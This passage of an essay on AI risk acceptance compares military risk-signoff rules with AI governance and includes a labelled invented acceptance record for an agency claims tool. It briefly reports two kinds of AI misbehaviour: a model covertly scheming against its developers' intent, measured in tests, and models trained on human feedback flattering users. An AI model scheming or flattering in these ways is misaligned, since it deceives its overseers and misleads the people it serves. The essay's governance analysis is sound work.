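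The Pentagon has also been in dispute with a supplier, Anthropic, over who may limit the use of its AI models. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March 2026 with coercive measures that the association calls unprecedented.

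The defense rule gives contractors no vote on risk acceptance. That makes sense for a vehicle built to the government's specification, because the government owns the risk and has the contractor's safety data. But the supplier of a general-purpose model may understand the model's failures better than the buyer. A program could leave the decision to its own officials but include the supplier's written objections in the decision package, so that the official who signs has read them.

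### Risk owners in recent research

Researchers have begun to apply similar ideas to the most capable AI models, mostly through safety cases, which are assurance cases concerned only with safety. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) propose that developers keep hazard logs and document everything they have done about each remaining risk. A "risk owner" then decides whether to accept that risk or spend more to reduce it.

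They criticize existing safety cases for AI for concentrating on the moment of release. In their comparison, an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, not merely because it passed its final tests. A developer should therefore also record decisions about training data and methods, some of which it makes months before it has a finished model to test.

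One of their examples concerns a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. The developer cannot remove all of it from the training data, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests, then adds further safety training. But human feedback can also make a model more likely to flatter its users, and the risk owner may choose to accept that side effect. A hazard tracking system would need a separate entry for the flattery, because it harms different people from those the refusals protect.

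Feakins and colleagues regard risk acceptance as "implicit" in much of what AI companies already publish, including the reports that accompany new models. This is too generous to the companies, because a report may describe a remaining danger in detail without identifying anyone who decided it was acceptable. The paper also does not specify how senior the risk owner should be.

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, pay more attention to who bears the risk. They write about robots that keep learning after deployment and may act against human values in ways that nobody predicted. In their view, the remaining risk is acceptable only if developers have credibly limited it, can justify it publicly and can revise their judgment later. Whether it can be justified depends partly on who bears it, who has the power to accept it, and who can obtain protection or compensation.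 At the benefits agency, claimants bear the risk and the claims manager accepts it, so the claimants' main protection is an appeal.

The framework by Kapusta and colleagues draws most directly on 882E. Their framework requires "relevant stakeholders" to accept the overall argument that a system is safe enough, but it does not specify who fills any role. A defense program could assign the roles to the officials in DoDI 5000.88, but a civilian agency or company would have to create its own tiers.

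### What carries over

The most useful practice to copy is a dated signature tied to an exact configuration. For an AI system, this includes the model version, its instructions, tools and safeguards, and the people who may use it. If the vendor replaces the model behind the claims tool, the recommendations may change even though the agency's software looks the same. Under M-25-21, the agency must plan for reassessment after "significant modifications", but a vendor and an agency may disagree about what is significant. It is safer for the acceptance to lapse whenever the model version changes, with a short list of standard tests for minor updates.

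It also makes sense to treat missing evidence as a risk. M-25-21 allows an agency without access to a model's code or data to test it in other ways, such as by checking its answers to questions. Such tests are practical, but the signatory should know what they cannot establish. Suppose the agency tries the model on 2,000 past claims and finds no wrongful recommendation to stop a payment. By the rule of thumb used earlier for test results, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 670. With 300,000 claims a year, that would be up to 450 wrongful recommendations annually.

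An acceptance record for the claims tool might look like this. All the details are invented.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The model recommends stopping an eligible person's payments, and the caseworker agrees |
| Configuration | Model version 4.1; agency instructions of March 3; a caseworker reviews every recommendation |
| Exposure | 300,000 claims a year |
| Evidence | No wrongful recommendation in 2,000 past claims; up to 450 a year remain possible |
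| Missing evidence | No tests on claims translated from other languages; the vendor withholds its training data |
| Limits | Payments continue during an appeal; the tool does not handle translated claims |
| Views of those exposed | A disability organization wants claimants to receive the model's reasons |
| Decision | Deputy head of the agency; name, signature and date; ends after six months or when the configuration changes |

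The deputy head could refuse or ask for 10,000 more test claims. A signature alone would not protect claimants, and the Osprey program shows how long known risks can remain when nobody has to act on the record. With an expiry date, someone at least has to look at the missing evidence again.

### Harms and probabilities outside the matrix

An agency that copied the 882E matrix might rate a disabled person's wrongful loss of a month's income as Negligible, because the severity categories were not written for that kind of harm. The agency would need its own categories, such as loss of income for more than 30 days. The wider definition of harm in Kapusta and colleagues' framework would allow such categories, but the framework has no severity scale.

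The matrix also fails at the other extreme, because "Catastrophic" covers anything from one death to human extinction. Suppose releasing a model carried a one in ten million chance of killing all eight billion people, which is 800 expected deaths. On a scale where anything below one in a million is Improbable, the risk would be coded 1E and rated Medium, so a program manager could accept it without anyone's concurrence.

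Feakins and colleagues point out the opposite problem. If human extinction counts as infinitely severe, even a negligible chance of it is an infinite risk, and the calculation cannot distinguish between such risks. They suggest the British ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test, which requires reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But no cost is grossly disproportionate to preventing an infinite harm, so the test would never permit release. If the harm is finite, someone still has to estimate it. A simpler solution is to add a severity category above Catastrophic and send every hazard in it to the most senior authority, whatever its estimated probability.

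Those probabilities are mostly unknown. OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research reported cutting a model's rate of scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend) from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the developer may then accept the remainder as residual risk. But the rate was measured in tests, and nobody knows how often a deployed model encounters similar situations. If it encountered them 10,000 times a day, a rate of 1 percent would mean 100 cases, and the developer would still not know how many could hurt someone.

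One reply is that 882E doesn't need a failure rate for software either, because it assigns a risk level to any required work that engineers leave undone. AI developers could use the same method if they had an agreed list of required work. Feakins and colleagues find that frontier AI lacks the established standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements. Until there is an agreed list, a company could write its own and include only work it already knows it can complete.

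### A public without a representative

The defense rule can require concurrence because the department knows which command's people will use a vehicle. A general-purpose model can harm people who never use it, such as a pensioner who loses their savings to an AI-written scam. No organization can concur on that person's behalf before release.

M-25-21 gives the public other forms of influence by requiring agencies, where appropriate, to let people comment on a high-impact use and appeal a decision that harms them. Appeals matter a great deal to a claimant who has lost a payment, but they come after the harm. Although comments may come earlier, the official can accept the risk despite them.

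A regulator could speak for the public instead. The EU's AI Office receives companies' reports under the code of practice and has legal powers over providers of general-purpose models, but a company does not need the office's concurrence before it releases a model. Tucker (2026) reports in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the US government has been working with AI companies on safeguards for advanced models, and that the details of the process are largely confidential. Secrecy may keep dangerous information from attackers, but it also prevents the public from finding out whether any official objected to a release.

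The EU's AI Act goes further than 882E by covering a system's total remaining risk. Van Lier and colleagues explain that Article 9(5) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make sure that both this total and the risk remaining from each hazard are acceptable. Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, described a draft of the article as a backup for risks that remain after a provider has met the law's other requirements. But the provider still judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the Act does not fully define "acceptable".

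### Executives who gain from a release

A defense acquisition executive is under pressure to deliver equipment, but does not normally profit when a program fields a vehicle. The chief executive of an AI company may gain money, investors and market share from releasing a model. The chief executive's signature still proves who knew about the risk and chose to go ahead, but these incentives make it weaker evidence that the risk was worth taking.

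Companies can reply that their boards may overrule the chief executive, and that a harmful release would also damage the company. Both points are somewhat convincing, especially for failures that customers would notice quickly. They are less convincing for a small chance of a disaster too large for the company ever to pay for, because most of that loss would fall on other people.

Another reply is that delay has risks too. If a careful company waits six months, a less careful competitor may release a similar model first. This may sometimes be true, and it belongs in the decision package with evidence, such as the competitor's likely release date and the safeguards its model would lack. Without evidence, any company could use this argument to justify any release.

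Outside assessors could reduce the conflict of interest. Like the Air Force's technical authority, an assessor would confirm the risk level before anyone accepted the risk. The assessor would also list the missing tests and report both directly to the board. This works only if the assessor can examine the model before release, can publish its objections and does not need a favorable finding to win its next contract. Even then, the assessor would have no authority to accept a risk for the public.

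A regulator could have that authority, at least for the most serious risks. It might know less about the model than the company does, and its review would take time. A government is also not always more cautious than the company. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company wanted to keep restrictions that the government wanted to remove. A regulator that must concur with a release should therefore be independent of the agencies that want to use the model.

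Under the combined arrangement, a company executive would sign to accept each serious risk after an outside assessor confirms its level. For risks that could kill large numbers of people, the regulator would also have to concur before the system is released. Companies could adopt the signature and the outside check now, but only a legislature can give a regulator the power to block a release.
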